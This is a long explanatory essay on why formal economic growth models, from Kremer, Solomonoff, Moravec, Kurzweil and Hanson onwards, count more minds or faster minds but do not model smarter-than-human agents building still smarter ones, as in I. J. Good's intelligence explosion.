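# Why formal models of future growth leave out smarter-than-human agents that build still smarter agents

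## What growth models describe and what is said to be missing

An intelligence explosion, in the original sense, is a process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines produce successors that are even better at it. The term comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

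Good had been developing this idea for some years. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), a lecture at IBM, already suggested that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) described the steps in more detail. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matched a baby, then, for slightly more money, one that matched a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would come in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially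 bred human geniuses. His argument is therefore about better minds in general, whether human or machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any of them. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best they could have designed. Because it is itself a machine they designed, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.

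The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, how long each round takes, or whether the improvements grow or shrink. Economists' standard tool for such questions is the growth model.

### The growth equation

A growth model is a set of equations for how an economy changes over time. In a typical one, workers (labour) use equipment and buildings (capital), together with what people know about how to make things (technology, or knowledge), to produce output. People consume some of the output and turn the rest into new capital. Some workers do research, which adds to knowledge and so raises what everyone else can produce. The modeller writes down how fast each quantity changes given the present level of the others, picks starting values, and works out what follows.

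The most important equation here is the one for knowledge, which economists call the idea production function. It gives the speed at which technology improves for a given research effort and stock of existing knowledge. In Charles Jones's (2025) rough version, economic growth equals research productivity times research effort. Effort has kept rising, while productivity has kept falling because ideas are getting harder to find. In the United States the two trends have roughly cancelled out, leaving growth of about 2 per cent a year.

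To see what such feedback can do, it helps to strip the model down to one quantity, A, whose speed of growth depends only on its own level:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which A is increasing. The constant k scales that rate. The growth exponent p determines how strongly a larger A speeds up its own growth, and nearly all of the model's interesting behavior depends on whether p is below, equal to or above 1. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

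| Year | p = 0.75 | p = 1 | p = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 7 | 12 | 33 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

All three columns start out growing at 50 per cent a year, and for the first couple of years it would be hard to tell them apart. With p = 1 the rate stays at 50 per cent for ever, which is exponential growth. With p = 0.75 the rate falls as A rises, and by year 8 it has halved. With p = 1.25 the rate climbs to 100 per cent a year by year 4, 200 per cent by year 6 and 400 per cent by year 7. The first doubling takes about 1.27 years, and each later one takes about 84 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into eight years, so A has no finite value at year 8, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

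The singularity is a property of the equation, and few people treat it as a forecast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite; they expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Some economists have gone further and rejected the equation because of the singularity. In his 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg discusses a paper in which Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen accept a growth path as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from nothing at a finite date in the past. Values of p above 1 break the condition about the future, and values below 1 break the condition about the past, so only exponential growth meets both. Sandberg thought this too strict, and it does seem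 too much to require a simple equation to hold for all time. A curve with p above 1 can describe growth well for a while, until something the modeller left out changes the path.

Growth can also outrun every exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, where the percentage growth rate rises without limit but A is finite on every date. The power law excludes this case, so models built on it make faster-than-exponential growth look as if it must become infinite by a certain date.

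So far A could stand for anything. With p = 1 the equation is a textbook model of an animal population. In growth economics A is usually technology, and in some recent work it is how efficiently computers run AI programs. A modeller can call A "intelligence", but the label adds nothing to the mathematics until somebody explains what one unit of intelligence is and why p should have a particular value.

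### Three claims that get run together

People who write about AI and very fast growth make at least three different claims, often in the same paragraph.

One claim is that the economy will speed up. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that American growth has held at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the rate. He expects "weak links", the steps in production that machines have not taken over, to slow the acceleration. He starts by asking what happens if machines can do every task a human can, which does not require them to be smarter than people.

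Another claim is that minds of about human ability will become cheap and numerous. A program can be copied in far less time than the decades it takes to raise and educate a skilled worker. Sandberg concluded from the models in his survey that if mental skill becomes cheap to copy, extremely rapid growth is likely to follow. At least to a first approximation, faster minds have the same effect as more minds, since a mind that runs ten times as fast gets more work done in a day. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which AIs get faster without getting more intelligent. In his example, computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs take over designing them. After a first doubling in two years, the designers run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

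Good claims that minds will become smarter and will design smarter ones. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as logically independent, and an example of his shows the difference. In it, each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent (supposing that intelligence can be measured in percentages). Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four years. Without the speed-up, the latest machine after twenty years and ten generations is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first, which is Good's process at a slow pace. With the speed-up alone, there are infinitely many generations of equally able minds, which is not what Good described.

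Each claim could be true without the others. An economy of human-level software workers might double in size every few months without containing anyone smarter than the smartest person alive today. A laboratory might build a series of increasingly intelligent machines while weak links elsewhere in the economy kept national output growing at its previous rate of 2 per cent a year.

The word "singularity" has made these ideas much harder to tell apart. Sandberg found nine meanings for it in the literature. "Accelerating change" is the claim about the economy and technology, and "intelligence explosion" is Good's. "Self-improving technology" falls between them. It means that better technology makes it quicker to develop more technology, a feedback loop like the one in Good's argument, except that the minds involved can be ordinary human ones. Cheap copied minds are not listed separately. Eliezer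 Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued for taking Good's idea seriously, had complained about the confusion on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that some of the claims contradict each other in their strong forms. Somebody who extends the historical trend in computer chips smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is assuming that the smarter minds make no difference to the trend.

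The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has since begun to change in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "software-driven intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating while the number of computers and human researchers stays fixed, and mentions a finite-time singularity as another reasonable definition. Both definitions are about the shape of the growth curve, while Good's was about who does the designing. The process he described could in principle follow a curve of almost any shape.

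### The two omissions

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) states the gap most exactly. Its example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers can do the work of skilled people and the economy doubles in a matter of months. Yudkowsky wrote that the model includes no agent smarter than any existing human and does not address whether such an agent could invent a still smarter one. He also wrote that formal modelling in general had ignored what happens when smarter-than-human agents drive science and technology, and that nobody had formally modelled those agents producing smarter ones.

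These omissions are separate, and a modeller could fix one without the other. Including a smarter-than-human agent in a growth model requires a variable for researchers' ability that can exceed the human range and does not reduce to a headcount in the equations. For that agent to build a smarter one, the model also needs an equation for this variable, in which the ability of today's designers determines the ability of tomorrow's. A model with the variable but not the equation could describe superhuman scientists who arrive from outside the model and speed everything up, but it could not explain where the next, better scientists come from.

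Sandberg's survey supports this more strongly than his closing remarks suggest. He labelled each kind of model with the meanings of "singularity" that it captures. Of the eighteen entries, thirteen kinds of model and five kinds of attempt to fit historical data, none is labelled "intelligence explosion" and only one is labelled "emergence of superintelligence". That entry is a simple sketch, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line and eventually passes it. So one model did include a machine smarter than people, which makes Yudkowsky's "entirely ignored" a slight overstatement. But machine intelligence in that model rises at a fixed rate regardless of its level, so a machine far above the human level contributes no more to its successor than one far below it.

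Sandberg himself wrote of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the most important problem in the field, because superintelligence could change humanity's situation more than anything else, for good or ill. He also thought it might be the hardest, because a model seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates". Finding bounds is a much smaller task than understanding such minds. A modeller might find limits on what a better mind could do, or on how quickly it could improve, without being able to follow its thoughts. Good had recognised the difficulty of understanding such minds in 1965, when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

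A model of Good's idea would fill the gap whether it predicted an intelligence explosion or a process that petered out. The outcome depends on an unknown quantity that Yudkowsky named "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much extra intelligence a mind gets by using its intelligence to produce more. The process runs away if each gain makes the next one easier, and peters out if each gain is much harder to achieve than the one before. Sandberg and Yudkowsky found no formal work in which one could ask which would happen.

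Economists have since built many models of AI systems doing AI research, and these come closer. But in August 2026 Ord wrote that such models describe a "labour explosion" because they treat A as efficiency, and that an "important gap of *actually modelling an intelligence explosion*" remained.

None of this shows that the modellers made a mistake. Every useful model leaves out most things, and it is natural to leave out a variable that nobody can define or measure. Whether that justifies the omission here depends on the reasons for it, and there are several possible ones. One is that growth models count minds by number, so that, as Tadepalli observes of the standard idea production function, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Intelligence also has no agreed scale, nobody knows the returns on reinvesting it, and all the historical data come from a world with only human minds.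 Finally, it may be impossible to predict what a mind better than one's own would do.

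## Early models of explosive growth and what they put in place of intelligence

Equations that produce explosive growth are easy to write, and many existed before 2010. Four of the best known come from an economist and three computer scientists. In all four, a quantity helps speed up its own growth, as intelligence does in Good's argument, but that quantity is population in one model and computing in the other three.

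### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) set out to explain why the human population grew faster and faster over most of the last million years. Kremer assumes that a larger population produces more inventions, because each person has the same chance of inventing something and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Following Malthus, Kremer also assumes that population rises until income falls back to subsistence level, so better technology leads to a larger population.

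Write N for population, A for technology and g for each person's research productivity. Technology then grows at the rate gN. Because technology limits population, population grows in step with it, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to N:

dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and it leads to a finite-time singularity. Up to about 1960 it describes the past reasonably well. In Kremer's data there were about 170 million people in the year 1, and their number was growing by 0.06 per cent a year. By 1900 there were 1.6 billion, growing by 0.8 per cent a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent. With exponential growth the percentage would have stayed the same throughout.

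Kremer's model includes no agents smarter than humans. A larger population produces more new ideas because it contains proportionally more people "lucky or smart enough" to have them, but the distribution of talent stays the same.

Later parts of the paper let g vary. People may do more research when they are richer, have better technology to build on, or live among many others and can specialise. These conditions make researchers more productive but not more intelligent. Growth is still explosive under Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the exponent in the population equation only falls from 2 to about 1.7, because more and more people are looking for ideas.

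### Computers that design computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published eight years before Kremer's paper, Solomonoff (1985) worked out a similar loop involving machines. He imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He thought it would take about ten more years to build ten thousand copies, which together would match all the creative people in computer science, and his equations start at that point.

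Let C be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, measured so that C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on machines. Then

dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

The top equation describes how spending buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The other describes how a larger community of researchers makes computing cheaper at a faster percentage rate. A is a constant here, unrelated to the technology variable in other models. Solomonoff set it to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of fixed size 1 would double x every four years, as human engineers were then doing.

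The two equations combine into one. The equation for x is the same as dx/dt = ACx, and dividing this by dC/dt = Rx gives dx/dC = AC/R. Since C and x both start at 1, it follows that Rx = R + A(C² − 1)/2. But Rx is dC/dt, so

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the right-hand side is close to AC²/2, so the growth exponent is again 2 and C becomes infinite at a finite date for any budget R above zero. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and direct integration gives a singularity after about 4.5 years. With R = 0.1 it comes after 11.0 years, and with R = 0.01 after 21.4, so cutting the budget to a hundredth delays it by only 17 years. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, and Sandberg repeats those figures, but the differences are too small to matter.

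The middle case is Solomonoff's own example, with ten thousand machines costing $100 million and a budget of $10 million a year. The community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the singularity.

Solomonoff wrote that some of the most important abilities of very intelligent machines depend on their being "much more intelligent than humans". But to estimate how soon such machines would come, he counted duplicates of the first human-level machine. In his equation, money buys additional researchers, who make the next ones cheaper.

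Solomonoff came closer to including ability in an afterthought at the end of his paper. Two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one. They produce far more if they communicate very well, but speech limits how much they can share, and they have little access to each other's wordless thinking. The parts of one large machine would have no such barrier, so he expected a machine n times as large to do much more than n times as much science. If he had put this in his equations, one big mind would have counted for more than many small ones. He used it only to revise his estimate of the size of a machine equivalent to the whole community, which he concluded could be smaller by a factor of at least 3 to 10.

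The roboticist Hans Moravec set out to formalise a 1993 argument by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that was explicitly about smarter minds. Vinge had argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of "still more intelligent entities" on a still shorter time scale. Sandberg describes this passage as a restatement of Good. But Vinge supported it with an analogy about speed. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and machines would run the same kind of trials faster still.

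The equations were also about speed. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) relates the world's knowledge, W, to the speed and memory of computers, V. Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies V, so that V = e^W. For example, one discovery might halve the computation a task needs and another might fit twice as many circuits into the same space, together making computers four times as powerful. As long as humans do the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law.

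If computers do all the research and produce knowledge (W) in proportion to their speed (V), then dW/dt = V. Each addition to W multiplies V, so dV/dt = V², and the exponent is again 2. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, humans keep contributing at their old pace, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Growth in this version is indistinguishable from Moore's law for a long time before it also reaches a singularity.

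Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remained when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in direct proportion. To his surprise, it appeared somewhere between these cases, where he would have expected tame behavior. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, and that an exponent closer to 1 only postpones it. In his units, the singularity comes at time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for 1.1, and time 100 for 1.01. He also found that under dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This equation is closely related to the example that Ord gave in 2026.

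The speed explosion that Chalmers describes belongs to the same family. Computer speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, with the whole series taking four years. The equation dV/dt = V²/4 gives the same speeds of 2, 4 and 8 at years 2, 3 and 3.5. The designers spend two years of their own time on every doubling. They finish the tenth about a day and a half before the four years are up, after twenty years by their own clocks, and they have the computers that human engineers, also taking two years per doubling, would have had after twenty calendar years. The speedup produces a fixed sequence of designs in less time, and a human-level mind could have reached any of them by working for longer.

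The fourth model has no singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had plotted the computing power that a dollar bought over the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started from a plain feedback loop in which computing power is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That gives ordinary exponential growth, which doesn't match the shrinking doubling times. He therefore added spending on computers, which grows exponentially by itself:

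dW/dt = c e^(at) W

where c and a are constants. The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially, and knowledge follows an exponential of an exponential. (The solution printed in 2001 is a slip, with an exponent that rises only as the square of time. Kurzweil gave the right form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.)

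All the acceleration comes from the spending term, which nothing else in the model affects. Sandberg wondered why, since a world made richer by knowledge would presumably spend more on computers. With any such feedback, the model would have a finite-time singularity like the others. Kurzweil shows in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* that growth exponents above 1 produce singularities, but he rejects them because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy.

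In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil does imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who invent ways to become more intelligent still. This is the process Good described. Kurzweil estimates that a year of their work would be like a millennium, and that once they are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. But a century has about 877,000 hours, so the increase in speed accounts for the whole gain, and the increase in intelligence contributes nothing to his estimate.

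His forecasts treat intelligence the same way. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 and that of the human race, taken as ten billion brains, by about 2049. His curve continues smoothly through both dates, which is the kind of extrapolation past human level that Yudkowsky had complained about.

### Were these models of an intelligence explosion?

Ord and Sandberg classify the models of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil differently. Ord writes that the three used equations "to model the dynamics of an intelligence explosion". Sandberg labelled all three models "accelerating change" and "self-improving technology", but not "intelligence explosion". If Ord's description is right, there was a counterexample in 1985 to Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that formal modelling had "entirely ignored" smarter-than-human agents.

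In Solomonoff's model, machines do research, the research improves machines, and nothing stops the process at the human level. His last milestone is a single machine with many times the capacity of the computer science community. Most people would call a machine superhuman if it did in one year what a whole field would otherwise do in a century.

It is hard to say what makes such a machine superhuman. In Solomonoff's equations, a community of size 100 improves computers as much in one year as a community of size 1 does in a hundred years, because only the total amount of research work matters. The same is true of the other models, though they use different units of work.

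| Model | Equation for the quantity that grows | Work that adds up to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | dN/dt = cN² | Years lived by human beings |
| Solomonoff | dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R | Years worked by a community of the original size |
| Moravec, computers only | dV/dt = V² | Computer running time multiplied by speed |
| Kurzweil | dW/dt = c e^(at) W | Computing power per dollar multiplied by dollars and time |

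In all of these models, a problem can require more work but never a better mind, and ordinary minds can do that work if there are enough of them or they have enough time.

Treating Moravec's dV/dt = V² as a formal version of Good's argument, with V as intelligence instead of computer speed, would require an argument that a computer with twice the speed is a mind with twice the ability. Two of the modellers give reasons to doubt this. Kurzweil called enough hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability, since the software matters too. Solomonoff's afterthought implies that a large mind is worth more than its share of the computing power.

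Elsewhere in the same paper, Ord applies a stricter standard and says that recent economic models describe only a labour explosion. These models calculate the amount of AI labour by multiplying the number of computers by the efficiency of the software, and Ord notes in a footnote that Solomonoff and Moravec did the same "much earlier". By that standard, Solomonoff's and Moravec's models also describe labour explosions. Ord's more generous phrase describes their subject more accurately than it describes their equations.

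"Entirely ignored" is too strong, because by 1985 Solomonoff had published equations in which machines take over research and speed up the improvement of machines. But none of the four models contradicts Yudkowsky's narrower point that nobody had formally modelled smarter-than-human agents producing still smarter ones.

Leaving out smarter minds might still be harmless. Ord regards a labour explosion as something like a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could also use that research to make themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that were faster. If a growing number of human-level minds produces a singularity within eleven years, adding smarter minds can hardly make the conclusion more dramatic. This defence is reasonable for anyone who trusts the exponent of 2, but it is weaker if computing stops getting cheaper. Progress would then depend on whether smarter minds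 could find a way around that obstacle, which a model of equal minds cannot address.

### How economists ruled out explosive growth

Economists mostly avoided such equations. Sandberg noticed that published growth models tended to use equations for knowledge that excluded "unrealistic" explosions. In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (2005; journal version 2007), Hakenes and Irmen turned this habit into two conditions, which Sandberg thought too strict. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date in the future, and it must not have started from nothing at a finite date in the past.

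The condition about the future comes from Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory. In a standard production function, infinite knowledge would give everybody an infinite income, which Hakenes and Irmen consider absurd. The condition about the past is their own, and it also requires knowledge to shrink towards zero further back in time. Modellers usually take the starting level of knowledge as given by history and run the equation forwards. Hakenes and Irmen objected that this implicitly assumes a break just before the starting date, since the same equation ought to explain how the economy reached that level.

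For the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p different from 1, and A₀ the level at time zero, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

Suppose again that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year. With p = 1.25, the term in square brackets reaches zero at year 8, and A becomes infinite because the outer exponent is negative. With p = 0.75, which gives the slowing curve, the term reaches zero at year −8, and so does A. Only p = 1, exponential growth, keeps A finite and above zero at all times.

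Hakenes and Irmen present their result as a problem for the usual equations, and it should not be taken as an argument that knowledge really does grow exponentially. They stress that an exponent of exactly 1 is a special case with, roughly speaking, zero probability. The problem gets worse in richer models. If the population grows exponentially, even p = 1 fails, because knowledge then stays above a fixed positive level however far back one goes, or, as they put it, "was around before man". Kurzweil's equation has exactly this form, with growing expenditure in place of growing population, so his double exponential passes the test for the future but fails the one for the past. When population depends on income, as in Kremer's model, a path that passes both tests again exists only in special cases.

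Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, criticised models that depend on constant returns to capital as resting on "a very nonrobust assumption". An economist who agrees with him on both points has to reject exponents above 1 as impossible and an exponent of exactly 1 as too fragile. That leaves exponents below 1, where growth driven by knowledge alone gradually slows down and something else, such as a rising population, has to keep it going. Economists went on using such equations even though they fail the test for the past in all but special cases, so in practice they chose equations mainly by the condition about the future.

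Sandberg supports his reply by comparing growth models to the theory of gravity, whose equations contain singularities. Physicists treat these as limits of the theory and still use it. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, and would take an approaching infinity as a sign that growth will soon change character or that some factor outside the model will soon matter.

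Solomonoff had said much the same about his own equations in 1985. Infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the assumption most likely to fail. He conceded that "Infinity is a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold growth of the community. In his example, the equation could fail a month before the singularity and still correctly predict that growth. Some such failure has to come, because the thirtieth doubling in the halving series would take about a tenth of a second, and the designers would have to design and build a new generation of computers in that time. Ord makes the more general point that growth can reach a singularity only if the time needed to go once round the loop shrinks towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when that time can shrink no further.

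The history of population supports Sandberg, but it also shows that a singularity, though a sign that a model will fail, does not indicate how soon. Kremer's simple equation was roughly right for a very long time. Continued from the figures for 1960, it makes the population infinite in about 2010. "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, had made a similar fit. Growth had started to slow by the 1970s, probably because, as in Kremer's fuller model, population growth declines once people are rich enough. Rejecting the equation because of its singularity would have been a mistake. But the equation failed some forty years before the infinite date, when the population was still growing by only 2 per cent a year.

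None of this explains why smarter agents are missing. Hakenes and Irmen's conditions restrict the shape of a growth path, and they would exclude a population explosion as readily as an intelligence explosion. A model in which each generation of machines is smarter than the last, by smaller and smaller steps, would satisfy the condition about the future. The computer scientists also left out smarter agents, even though two of them published equations with singularities.

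Economists have meanwhile become more willing to consider explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that Sandberg wrote before mainstream economists had begun to analyse such possibilities, and that most of the models in his survey don't try to fit into standard economics. Their review fills that gap, and growth faster than any exponential is a common result in it. In their simplest example, robots can do all the work that people do, and technology steadily raises the number of robots that each robot can build in a year. The robot population doubles in one year and triples in the next, but no robot has to be smarter than the people it replaces.

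## More minds or smarter minds

In 2013, Yudkowsky singled out Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), which models machines that replace people one for one. Hanson examined how growth, wages and population would change once computers were cheap and capable enough to do most human jobs. His equations cover any machine that can take over a person's job. He mentions emulations, computer simulations of scanned human brains, as one possible route, though Yudkowsky describes the paper as being about them.

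### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson took a textbook growth model and changed it as little as possible. Output, Y, is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education and training. Each exponent gives the response of output to one input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. The change is in labour:

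L = H + U

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to substitute for humans. These machines compete with human workers, while ordinary computers make human workers more valuable.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because ordinary computers are a better investment. Wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Eventually computers become so cheap, and wages so high, that a machine worker is as good an investment as an ordinary computer. From then on investors buy both, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

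Growth speeds up at the same point. Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. Before machine workers arrive, steady growth in output is

(a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards it is

(a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − γ − α)

The exponent on labour, α, used to multiply the slow growth of the human population, but now it multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices. It also shrinks the denominator, because the economy can now turn output into more workers, who produce more output.

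Hanson chose cautious values of α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumed that technology grows by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year with them, doubling every 18 months. The doubling time with machine workers falls below six months if the exponents are a fifth larger and technology grows more slowly, to keep the starting growth rate about the same. In the 18-month case, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months and the wage halves every two years. People can still become richer, provided they own a constant share of the capital.

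So far, technology has improved at a fixed rate set outside the model. Hanson also tried a version with feedback, in which technology improves as the economy gains experience of producing things, and computers get cheaper as it gains experience of using them. In this version, if machines take over a little of the work and the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to just 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson set this version aside so that nobody could attribute the dramatic results to a peculiar assumption.

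None of these results depends on machines being smarter than people. A unit of U does exactly what a unit of H does. In the most detailed version, Hanson assumes that humans have the advantage in every kind of job, and suggests this is because they are "smarter" and have more general knowledge and skill. Machines take jobs because they are cheap. Yudkowsky's description of the paper is therefore right.

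### Turning ability into a headcount

Economists often convert workers of differing ability into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, which they call effective labour. A fruit picker who fills twice as many baskets as the others counts as two pickers. The argument for treating thinking machines the same way is that a better mind does the same tasks as an ordinary one, only faster, so some number of ordinary workers could match it. If that is right, a model that counts effective workers leaves nothing out.

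Hanson uses a conversion of this kind when he divides the economy into many types of job. To calculate the output in each job, he multiplies the number of human workers by a human advantage, which differs from job to job, and adds the number of machine workers. With an advantage of 3, one person produces as much as three machines. A modeller could represent a superhuman machine by setting the advantage to 0.01, so that one machine produces as much as a hundred people, but a hundred people could then replace it.

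In much work, such as checking invoices or translating a manual, a better mind is just a faster one. But a better mind can also do work that an ordinary mind can't do at all. Someone who can't see how to prove a theorem may still not see it after ten years.

Whether enough ordinary workers could make up for this depends on how their output grows with their number. Suppose that n workers together produce the square root of n. A mind that produces ten times as much as one worker is then worth a hundred workers, and a mind that produces a thousand times as much is worth a million. The conversion still works, though it takes disproportionately many workers. Now suppose instead that n workers produce 10 − 9/n. One worker produces 1, and no number of workers can produce 10, so a mind that produces 11 has no equivalent in ordinary workers. The conversion therefore assumes that the output of ordinary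 workers has no ceiling below what the better mind can produce, which may be true of some tasks but not others.

Even where a smarter machine is equivalent to some number of people, counting loses information unless the model also tracks how that number changes. If today's machine is equivalent to three people and it designs a successor equivalent to five, the change from three to five is the process Good described. A modeller who tracks only the number of machines multiplied by the number of people each is equivalent to can't tell this change apart from building two-thirds more of the same machine. Several recent models of AI research track only such a product, with software efficiency in place of the equivalent number of people.

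### Why Yudkowsky ranks numbers last

Yudkowsky thinks extra minds are a poor substitute for better ones. Taken together, his arguments imply that the quality of a mind's thinking matters most, followed by its size and speed, and then by the number of minds.

Some of the evidence on whether more minds can match a smarter one comes from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a game over the internet against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point. About five thousand voted on a typical move, with help from several strong young players. Numbers partly made up for ability, since the team played far better than its best member would have alone, but it still lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky says the team had roughly ten thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov, but its members could share information only through speech and argument, while the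 synapses in Kasparov's brain could exchange it directly. Most of the voters were weak players, though. Yudkowsky also later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and says this weakens the evidence a good deal.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is the history of science. The number of scientists has increased enormously, but it seems to him that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Jones explains this kind of pattern by arguing that ideas are getting harder to find, which keeps the number of scientists in the equation but reduces how much each one contributes. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions and the difficulty of passing knowledge from one brain to another, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. The record of slow progress fits either explanation, but if Yudkowsky is right, a thousand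 copies of one program might work together much better than a thousand scientists.

A third possibility is that discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because the next advances depend on ones that its researchers have yet to make. If so, faster minds are not roughly equivalent to more minds, because a mind that runs ten times as fast can take ten years' worth of successive steps in one year, and ten minds at normal speed can't. But he thinks doubling the speed of every astronomer would just leave them waiting for telescope time. He expects most of the gains to come from better algorithms.

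The argument that smarter minds matter more than additional ones starts from a comparison with chimpanzees. People can grasp concepts that, according to Yudkowsky, a chimpanzee can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. If so, a million chimpanzees can't represent it either, and their output at accounting would stay at zero however many were added.

Yudkowsky also gives the best defence of simply counting minds, despite the chimpanzee example. People can pool what they learn, unlike chimpanzees, so perhaps the human advantage comes mostly from large numbers of people sharing knowledge, together with a threshold of abstract thought that our ancestors crossed once. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. If something like that is true, chimpanzees are a special case, and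 it may be enough to count the minds on our side of the threshold.

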